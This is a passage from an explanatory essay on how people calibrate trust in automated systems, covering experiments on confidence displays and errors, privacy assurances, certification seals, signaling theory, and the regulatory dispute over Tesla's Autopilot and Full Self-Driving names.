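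Some people object that users overreact to machine errors. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, for example, students came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make mistakes. The calculation partly answers this objection, because a careful reasoner's trust would fall steeply and recover more slowly after a confident error from a fairly new system.

Not every fall in trust is justified, though. If the same user had first seen 20 correct answers, each given with 95 percent confidence, one error would still leave her more than 99 percent sure that the stated confidence was sound. A large loss of trust would then be an overreaction, unless she had reason to think the system had changed, for instance through a software update.

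Slow recovery alone doesn't prove overreaction either. Suppose the overconfidence she suspects is milder, so that 90 percent of the answers given with 95 percent confidence are right. One error then lowers her belief that the system is sound only to 67 percent, but she needs 13 correct answers to restore it, because sound and mildly overconfident systems produce very similar results. Her reliance should barely change in the meantime, since she expects at least 90 percent accuracy in either case.

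There is little evidence on how people react outside experiments. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbot answers that are plausible but false. Trust had not changed for 49 percent of users, had fallen slightly for 20 percent, and a lot for 31 percent. Some of the last group had not known about such errors until the survey showed them an example, and one wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Such a loss of trust may be a sensible correction for someone who had assumed the answers were always right. The survey did not measure how accurate the answers had been for each person, so it cannot show how many people overreacted.

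### A few errors in a betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested how long the effect of confident errors lasts. Each of the 297 participants saw about 60 questions with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and immediately found out whether they had won.

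On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70 percent of the time. It showed a confidence of 45 to 85 percent when it was right and 20 to 55 percent when it was wrong, so its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. A control group saw only ordinary questions. Other groups saw ten ordinary questions, then between one and nine wrong answers with a confidence of 70 to 100 percent, then ordinary questions until the end.

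| Confident errors | Estimated fall in bets | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

Bets never returned to the control group's level, even though 45 ordinary questions followed the five errors. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen the errors judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. For any given bet, the possible win and loss were equal, so someone who is right 90 percent of the time earns most by betting the full ten cents every time, and betting less cost these people money.

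Lower bets mean that people were less sure of their own verdicts, for which the confidence figure was the main basis. This is narrower than a loss of trust in the AI, because a participant could also bet ten cents that it was wrong.

Some of the lasting caution was reasonable. Of the answers with a confidence above 70 percent, a typical participant had seen about three right and five wrong after the fifth error, and about 14 right and five wrong by the end. Anyone who gave all of these equal weight would expect such answers to be right about 74 percent of the time, although every one since the errors had been right. No ordinary answer had a confidence above 85 percent, so participants also could not learn whether the highest figures had become reliable.

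The slow recovery is also roughly what we would expect from the Bayesian example. Five confident errors in a row would reduce that user's belief from 80 percent to about 0.05 percent, and she would need about 30 correct answers at 95 percent confidence to restore it. After the errors, the game included only about 12 correct answers with confidence above 70 percent.

These results give little support to the idea that people overreact to a single error. One confident error lowered bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant. But only 27 people were in that group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The drop in bets also stopped growing after five errors, even though each further error was more evidence against the confidence figures.

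Five correct answers given with only 10 to 40 percent confidence also lowered bets, but by less than confident errors did. They reduced earnings almost as much. The control group gained about 5.2 cents per question after that point, compared with 4.2 cents for people who had seen underconfident answers and 4.0 for people who had seen confident errors. A designer who makes a system hesitant in order to avoid confident errors may therefore lose much of the benefit.

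Distrust also spread between topics. When the confident errors were all in trivia or all in mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and 0.53 cents on the other. Some spread makes sense when one system produces both sets of answers, since the same flaw in its confidence could affect both. The spread would be a fault if the errors came from a component that the system did not use for the other topic.

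Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so "lasting" damage here means damage that lasted a few minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction, but they did not test whether it lasts until the next day.

### Warning users about unreliable confidence

If a system's confidence figures are wrong, an honest designer might tell users so. The warning should lower their trust in the figures, but their trust in the answers should still match the system's accuracy. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 126 people each, that tested whether this happens. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but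 its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. People working alone got 65 percent right.

The first experiment gave participants no help in judging the AI. In the second, a message told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they saw the correct answers to ten practice tasks and the AI's overall accuracy on them. Neither experiment gave feedback on the 30 tasks that followed.

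| Measure | Overconfident AI, no warning | Overconfident AI, warning | Underconfident AI, no warning | Underconfident AI, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 26% | 74% | 29% | 76% |
| Trust in the confidence figures | 4.92 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 4.26 |
| Trust in the answers | 5.22 | 4.42 | 4.99 | 4.42 |
| Misuse rate | 41% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Disuse rate | 73% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
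| Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the warning reduced misuse (following wrong advice) but increased disuse (rejecting right advice), and final accuracy did not improve significantly. The warning about underconfidence did not significantly reduce disuse, the problem it should have solved. The disuse rate cannot be the share of all right advice that people rejected, because people with the overconfident AI and no warning adopted about 70 percent of its advice. The direction of these changes is therefore easier to interpret than their size.

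Lower trust was warranted in the confidence figures but not in the answers. In the second experiment, people with a well-calibrated AI also saw how accurate it was, and rated their trust in its answers at 5.01. The other two AIs were just as accurate. The result for the underconfident AI is especially odd. The message explained that such an AI might report 70 percent confidence and be right 90 percent of the time, yet people who read this trusted its answers less than people who had read no message. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, so overconfidence seems arrogant and low confidence seems like a lack of skill.

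People would have done better to subtract about ten points from each confidence figure the overconfident AI gave. An answer at 80 percent would then count as 70, which is still better than the 65 percent people achieved alone. Ten practice tasks gave them too little evidence to work out this correction from the results. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people corrected for overconfidence well, but they had 50 trials with feedback and a much more informative signal.

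The warning always came with the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered trust. Correcting the figures still seems better than warning about them, since people with the well-calibrated AI gained about 12 points in accuracy in both experiments. Where trust has already fallen too far, explanations may restore some of it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that showing explanations only when trust was low reduced underreliance, with the largest improvement for an overconfident AI.

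### Reassurance that suggests a danger

A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi and reads "These doors will always open in a fire" may start to worry about something they hadn't considered. The best evidence that reassurance can backfire like this comes from research on surveys and shopping, not on machines.

*Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) examines how privacy assurances affect people's willingness to take part in surveys. The researchers wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in the German town of Viernheim, inviting them to take part in a harmless-sounding survey called "Citizens 1988". Half of the letters promised confidentiality and came with a leaflet on data protection. Among those the researchers could reach, 41.9 percent agreed to take part without the promise and 22.2 percent with it.

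A smaller experiment with 48 students suggests why. Those who received the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions than the other students, and even thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands. A one-sentence promise of anonymity had no significant effect on these expectations. Hippler and colleagues argue that people assume a promise is made for a reason and conclude that the questions must be sensitive.

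This fall in trust was a fault because the leaflet led people to think the survey was sensitive when it was not. The practical damage is less certain. People who agreed despite the leaflet were more likely to return the questionnaire, so the final response rates were 25.8 percent without the promise and 19.0 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Later and larger studies show that reassurance often has no effect on response. Dillman, Singer and Clark compared two prominent confidentiality assurances on census forms in a sample of 30,000 households and found no significant difference in how many people completed the forms. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found no general benefit from stronger assurances but a small one when the questions were sensitive. This fits the explanation by Hippler and colleagues, because people who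 are asked sensitive questions already have the danger in mind, so a promise does not alert them to it.

The detail in an assurance seems to matter more than the promise itself. *A Proposed Model for Tailoring Confidentiality Information* (Edgar, Ridolfo and colleagues, 2018) drew on 151 interviews by American statistical agencies. A simple statement satisfied some people, while further detail sometimes worried people who had no concerns before. In the experiments behind *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements*, the stated probability of a data leak had no apparent effect on people's willingness to take part, but naming the possible harms made them less willing.

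Research on customers found a similar pattern. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) reports that formal privacy notices lowered trust and interest in buying, even when the notices emphasised protection. Most of the managers surveyed had expected the opposite. In Ohio State's *Online privacy notices*, Norton says that a financial services firm enrolled significantly fewer customers when it displayed its privacy protections prominently. The effect disappeared when customers already had a reason for distrust, or when the notice included words such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" In an interview published by Beck and Sanwal (2023), the researchers add that a notice with such words did better than no notice at all in one experiment. But any firm can add those words, so the gain in trust is no evidence of how safe customers' data is.

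A buyer can reasonably infer danger from a reassurance if unsafe products carry it more often than safe ones. Suppose 5 percent of household robots have a fault that could start a fire. If makers put a "fire-safe" label on 60 percent of the robots with the fault, perhaps after complaints, and on 20 percent of the others, a buyer who sees the label should raise the estimated risk from 5 to about 14 percent. If the law requires the label on every robot, seeing it should not change the estimate.

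These findings may transfer only partly to autonomous systems. In the surveys and shops, people were deciding whether to hand over data or money, and they feared misuse by an organisation. Someone who uses a robot or a chatbot regularly sees how well it performs, and in the dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, observed accuracy weakened the effect of what people had read beforehand. An assurance therefore seems most likely to lower trust among new users, and when it concerns dangers too rare for users to judge from experience. One of the pedestrians interviewed by Luo and colleagues said that even 85 or 95 percent confidence would feel insecure when crossing a road. Such figures draw attention to the chance of failure, even though a designer might regard them as reassuring.

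### Do general disclaimers help?

The most direct tests of safety messages about AI concern disclaimers, which openly warn of a danger. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults the same five chatbot conversations about health. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the conversations. The other groups first read cards that described particular risks and gave examples of inappropriate answers. Some sets of cards covered risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models produce such answers.

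The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health-specific cards lowered it further than the general ones. Explaining how the risks arise made no significant difference. People who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information than people who saw the usual line (3.85 against 3.97 out of 5).

Some results suggest that trust fell in the right direction. In the group without cards, people who knew less about AI trusted it more, and the cards narrowed that gap. The cards also reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a web search for medical questions and help with a disability, but not significantly for company or advice on healthy living. Trust would have better resolution if it fell most where mistakes are most harmful. But the experiment did not measure the accuracy of the answers or what people did with them,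 so it cannot show that trust ended up closer to the right level. It also cannot show whether the usual line has any effect, because every group saw a warning.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested how people used a language model's advice. On law school admission questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance more than highlighting uncertain words or removing the direct answer did. The disclaimer did not significantly increase the time people took. The other two methods did, and they reduced only overreliance. A disclaimer cannot show which answers are wrong, so it may have worked by prompting people to check. Checking is possible with a logic puzzle but much harder with a question about medication.

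The same experiments give a reason to be careful with self-reports like those Zhou, Tu and colleagues collected. People's confidence generally rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model. The cards might therefore have improved people's decisions without making them feel more confident, or made their decisions worse without their noticing.

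## Why should users believe an assurance from a party that wants their trust?

In most of the experiments described, researchers designed the display and had nothing to gain if people trusted it. In a product, the company that chooses the display usually earns more when people trust the system. A buyer who sees the word "safe" therefore has to ask whether the maker of an unsafe system would have displayed the same word.

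### When does a free claim carry information?

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cheap talk, which is messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. In their model, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't and wants the receiver to act somewhat differently than a fully informed receiver would. They found that such messages can carry some information, but less as the two parties' interests diverge.

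Suppose a system's reliability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and its maker wants users to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. Exact figures cannot be credible, because if users believed them, the maker of a system with 50 percent reliability would claim 60. A rougher message can still be credible. If makers call anything below 30 percent "low" and anything above it "high", users will estimate 15 percent when they see "low" and 65 percent when they see "high". The maker of a system with 20 percent reliability wants users to believe 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it has no reason to lie. If makers wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, five levels could be credible. If they wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, users could learn nothing from the message. A seller who gains from more trust however bad the system is cannot convey anything with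 a claim that any seller could make just as easily.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains that a signal can be believable if it is harder for bad senders to produce than for good ones. Employers cannot see how able applicants are, but a degree can indicate ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. An expensive advertising campaign costs the makers of good and bad systems the same, so it proves little when customers buy only once. Passing an independent test that bad systems usually fail is better evidence.

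A penalty for false claims also makes an assurance cost more for makers of bad systems than for makers of good ones. Suppose buyers would pay $1,000 for a system they knew was good and $500 for one they knew was bad, and 60 percent of systems are good. If displaying "safe" is free, every maker does it, because buyers would assume that a system without the display was bad. Buyers then learn nothing from the display and pay the average value, $800. The table shows what happens if a regulator catches a quarter of false claims and fines the maker for each system sold.

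| Fine | Average cost of a false claim | Bad systems that display "safe" | Chance that a system displaying "safe" is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100% | 60% |
| $1,000 | $250 | 100% | 60% |
| $1,600 | $400 | 37.5% | 80% |
| $2,400 | $600 | 0% | 100% |

The $1,000 fine changes nothing, because lying costs $250 on average and raises the price by $300. With the $1,600 fine, some makers of bad systems drop the claim. This makes the display more believable, so it raises the price by $400, which equals the average cost of lying. If the fine is above $2,000, lying is never profitable.

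The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If the regulator caught only one false claim in 50, the fine would have to exceed $25,000 to deter false claims. Detection is especially hard for systems that rarely fail, because a false claim about them can go unnoticed for years. A company's wish to keep its customers also deters false claims, but only if customers can find out about them.

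### Seals that selected the wrong websites

Buyers who doubt a seller can look for a third party's approval, but the third party may have its own reasons to be lenient. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, an organisation that sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. He compared about half a million popular websites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads to look for spyware. He also examined a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau.

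| Group of websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

As with the invented "fire-safe" label, a seal should raise trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to carry it. Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. He attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide are the keenest to get certified and can pass weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' accounts of their own practices and revoked only two certifications in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything.

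Certified sites also tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail an automated test. But when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the TRUSTe sites were still significantly less trustworthy. A harder objection to answer is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict junk mail volume or spyware, so a site could meet them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The seal might then have been accurate about privacy policies while misleading users who took it as a sign of good conduct in general. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

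TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a certifier can turn away 12 percent of applicants and still certify a worse-than-average group if the applicants were much worse to begin with.

The BBBOnLine result is encouraging but weak. If the seal made no difference, one would expect about seven of the 287 sites to be untrustworthy, so finding only three could easily be luck. Strict checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

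If users learned that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because users learn slowly and its first members were reputable. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. To make this comparison, he had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He proposed making certifiers liable for negligent approvals. In 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks. That is less than $200 per missed check, which is small compared with the fees it charged.

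### Certification labels for AI

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A certification label significantly increased trust and willingness to use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought that labels could ease their worries about privacy, but that worries about a model's performance would be harder to address.

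A later experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found no general effect of a seal on trust. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued it. This seems the more sensible reaction, since a seal's value depends on the checks behind it, though people could be wrong about which institutions check carefully. Both studies measured whether labels raise trust and did not test whether labelled systems would deserve it.

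*The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) proposes simple labels for machine learning, modelled on the care labels in clothes, and software that tests whether a method keeps its stated guarantees. The test makes a false label harder to obtain if someone other than the seller runs it and the guarantees cover what users care about.

### Warranted trust and the cues people use

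Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, and unwarranted otherwise. They test for this by asking whether changing the system's trustworthiness would change the user's trust.

Suppose two robots each succeed 80 percent of the time, and their users expect that. One displays a success rate calculated from its recent results, and the other has "80%" printed on its case. Both users' trust is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense. Then the robots' motors wear out, and both succeed only 60 percent of the time. The calculated rate falls and its user's trust falls with it, but the printed figure stays the same. Only the first user's trust was warranted, even before the motors wore out, because only the first robot's display depended on its performance.

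As Jacovi and colleagues point out, a trustworthy system can receive unwarranted trust, and nothing goes wrong as long as the system stays trustworthy. Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted. It is warranted if it comes from the system's inability to do what people count on it to do, but not if it comes from something like an ugly casing.

By this definition, in the earlier experiments where inflated confidence scores would have raised trust in a machine as much as accurate ones, the increase was largely unwarranted even among participants who saw accurate scores. A large enough penalty for false claims would help, because the maker of a bad system would then leave the claim off. Users' trust would then depend on the system's quality even if they never examined the system.

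People also rely on many cues that no one intended as claims. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes how AI systems supply these cues through the content they generate, the information they provide about themselves, and the way people interact with them. A user who notices a cue may apply a mental shortcut, such as assuming that a fluent answer comes from a competent source. Interaction features can affect trust even when they have nothing to do with the underlying model. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's name might seem more dependable without being more accurate.

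Liao and Sundar recommend that designers choose cues that are both warranted and "expensive", meaning hard for an untrustworthy system to imitate. A friendly tone meets neither criterion. A link to a source does better, but only for users who open it, as the chatbot experiments showed.

### What Tesla's names and warnings conveyed

A product's name is an assurance that every buyer sees. Tesla gave the name "Autopilot" to a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The industry classifies it as Level 2, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly.

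The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It excluded about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those 211 were fatal.

Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, so passing the checks did not mean a driver was watching the road.

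In another 111 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, often without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. This was partly a problem of temporal specificity, because the drivers' trust did not change when the car stopped steering itself.

Autopilot's design could also have discouraged supervision. It resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted, whereas competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Competitors also used more cautious names, with words such as "assist". NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the automation too much. The regulator's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

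The investigation does not show how many crashes the name caused, since it could not compare similar drivers using the same system under another name. A survey of about 2,000 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2019) tested the effect of names more directly, by giving people the names of five driver-assistance systems without the makers' names. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33 percent for any of the other four. This is good evidence that the name affects beliefs, although owners have also read the car's warnings and seen it drive.

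NHTSA could not establish Autopilot's crash rate because Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Tesla's published safety figures typically count the same kind of crash, so they leave out most other crashes.

### Did the warnings improve?

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million affected vehicles for a software update intended to strengthen the warnings and controls. Four months later, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the update worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The regulator had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in early tests with the cabin camera covered, the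 regulator found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

By late January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in almost 99 percent of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three further deadly US crashes in federal records that list Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), as engaged. The records do not establish that the system was to blame, and their redactions make it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims.

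### The dispute over the names

From May 2021, Tesla's website used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. The final decision, announced in the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), held that both terms were misleading. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the administrative law judge had written that the naming continued a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

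The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed its other product name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

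This removed the misleading terms but was a weak deterrent, because a company has little reason to avoid another misleading name if it can use one for more than four years and then escape the penalty by dropping it.

Tesla is also contesting the decision in court. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV presented no evidence of real consumer confusion, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings that they need supervision. The warnings count in Tesla's favour, but a buyer who reads both "Full Self-Driving" and "requires supervision" has received two conflicting assurances. The crash data suggest that many drivers did not act on the warning, though they may have understood it and grown careless anyway.

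Private lawsuits can make false claims expensive, but they do so unevenly. heise notes a $243 million judgment against Tesla, which the court held partly liable for a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot switched on. Buyers who say Tesla misled them about self-driving have had less success. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California customers sue together, because they could not show that all of them had seen the disputed statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. Few buyers will sue alone over a modest sum, so the expected penalty for a false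 claim falls if they cannot sue together.

European regulators had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval. Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and in October 2026 Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. In the United States the system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports.

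Much of the other marketing stayed the same. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was mostly a translation of the American one. It still included the claim that the system was "7x safer" than human drivers, with a footnote giving the basis for comparison as an estimated US average. German drivers cannot tell from that figure how the system compares with human drivers on their own roads.

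### Rules that make false assurances costly

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes two kinds of misleading marketing a crime. Companies may not use certain reserved terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving, or market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. Because likely confusion is the test for the second offence, a prosecutor would not need the proof of actual confusion that Tesla demands in California. The Act left the government to specify the reserved terms. The government consulted on them in 2025, when it planned to have the full system of regulation in place in the second half of 2027.

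The European Union's AI Act covers both the content and the wording of some assurances. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is, which accuracy metrics they used, and what circumstances could create risks. They must also design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

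An amendment has delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will not apply to most of the displays in the driving and chatbot experiments, because the Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-approval law and many everyday chatbot uses are not high-risk.

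Where they do apply, the instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, and an accurate overall figure may not help the person using it. In a study by Behzad and colleagues, telling people that an AI was right 80 percent of the time did not significantly improve their judgements. The duty is probably more useful as a deterrent, because regulators and customers can test a written accuracy figure.

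Companies bear these penalties, but a company may not know that its system's assurances are false. For example, many of the language models that Liu and colleagues tested rarely hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. A penalty can deter false assurances of this kind only if it leads the company to compare the system's assurances with its actual performance.

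## Should a system adapt its assurances to its users?

Even when a company has checked that its system's confidence figures match its results, users may overlook the figures, misread them or see them too late. The system can adapt its assurances to the user by choosing when to show them, making the user think before seeing an answer, or altering the displayed confidence to offset the way people misread it. Altering the confidence is the most contentious option, because it means showing users a figure that the company knows is wrong.

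### Showing a cue only when reliance goes wrong

A display that is always on takes attention, and people may stop looking at it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) proposed monitoring users' behavior and showing a cue only when they seem to rely on the system too much or too little.

The rule compares the system's chance of doing a task correctly, *P<sub>auto</sub>*, with the user's chance, *P<sub>man</sub>*. Someone who hands over a task presumably expects the system to do better than they would. If *P<sub>man</sub>* is higher, the choice counts as overtrust. If the user does the task by hand when *P<sub>auto</sub>* is higher, it counts as undertrust. In the experiment, a cue appeared when a participant wrongly relied on the system on the current task and had also done so on at least one of the previous two.

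Under the rule, a user's mistaken belief about a system's accuracy triggers a cue only if it leads her to the wrong choice. A user who thinks a system is right 95 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80, gets no cue if she would be right only 70 percent of the time herself, because handing the task over is still the better choice.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint they either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy fell to 50 percent. An indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout, and the instructions gave human accuracy as about 75 percent.

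| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue barely changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the indicator. The written message had the largest effect and was the only cue that led to significantly more manual inspection than no cue. People who saw it also distinguished potholes from clear road better (*d′* was 0.92, against 0.38 without a cue), but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

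Time pressure only partly explains why people relied on the drone. Inspecting by hand took about five seconds longer, and the researchers estimated that people had time to do it at about 14 of their 22 checkpoints. Most people could have inspected by hand much more often during the storm.

No group saw the same message at fixed moments, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from good timing rather than from the message itself. The researchers also knew the drone's accuracy because they had set it, and they tested only overtrust. They excluded 78 of the 194 participants for steering off course and not covering enough of the route.

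A real system would have to estimate both probabilities, and a chatbot has no "manual" button that shows what its user has decided. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for other signs in 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model whose answers contained plausible, deliberately planted errors. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who overrelied on the model often pasted whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly at the start. But pasting a correct paragraph does no harm, so these habits may identify careless users but not the answers they should reject.

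Detecting a user's trust becomes harder once the system starts to intervene. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a hypothetical car that asks its driver to look at roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready", which could reflect understanding or mere compliance. Similarly, people who switched to inspecting by hand after the drone's message may have been obeying it without trusting the drone any less.

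A system can also adapt in the wrong direction. In the first experiment in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, an image classifier requested help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50 percent. The threshold dropped by five points each time a participant ignored a request and rose by five each time a participant intervened without being asked. This matches requests to what people will accept, but someone who wrongly ignores requests will get fewer of them. Both classifiers in the experiment adapted this way, so the gains in trust and performance are not evidence that adapting helped.

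### Reporting again when conditions change

The timing of a report can also depend on events instead of the user's behaviour. Constantly recalculating a robot's chances of success takes a lot of computation, so the robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) ran a quick check every second and repeated the full assessment only when the check gave a surprising result.

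The check computes the surprise index by adding up the probabilities of all events less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot's model predicts that the robot will travel 5 metres in ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it has gone 4.5 metres, the index is about 0.62, and nothing happens. If it has gone only 2.5 metres, the index is about 0.01. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the robot simulates the rest of the journey again and sends its supervisor a new confidence label.

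A higher threshold kept the robot's reports more accurate but used more computing time. In simulation, the quick check took 0.003 seconds and the full assessment about 46 seconds. A supervisor can wait that long when a robot has stopped in front of a box, but a driver approaching a stationary lorry needs an assessment sooner.

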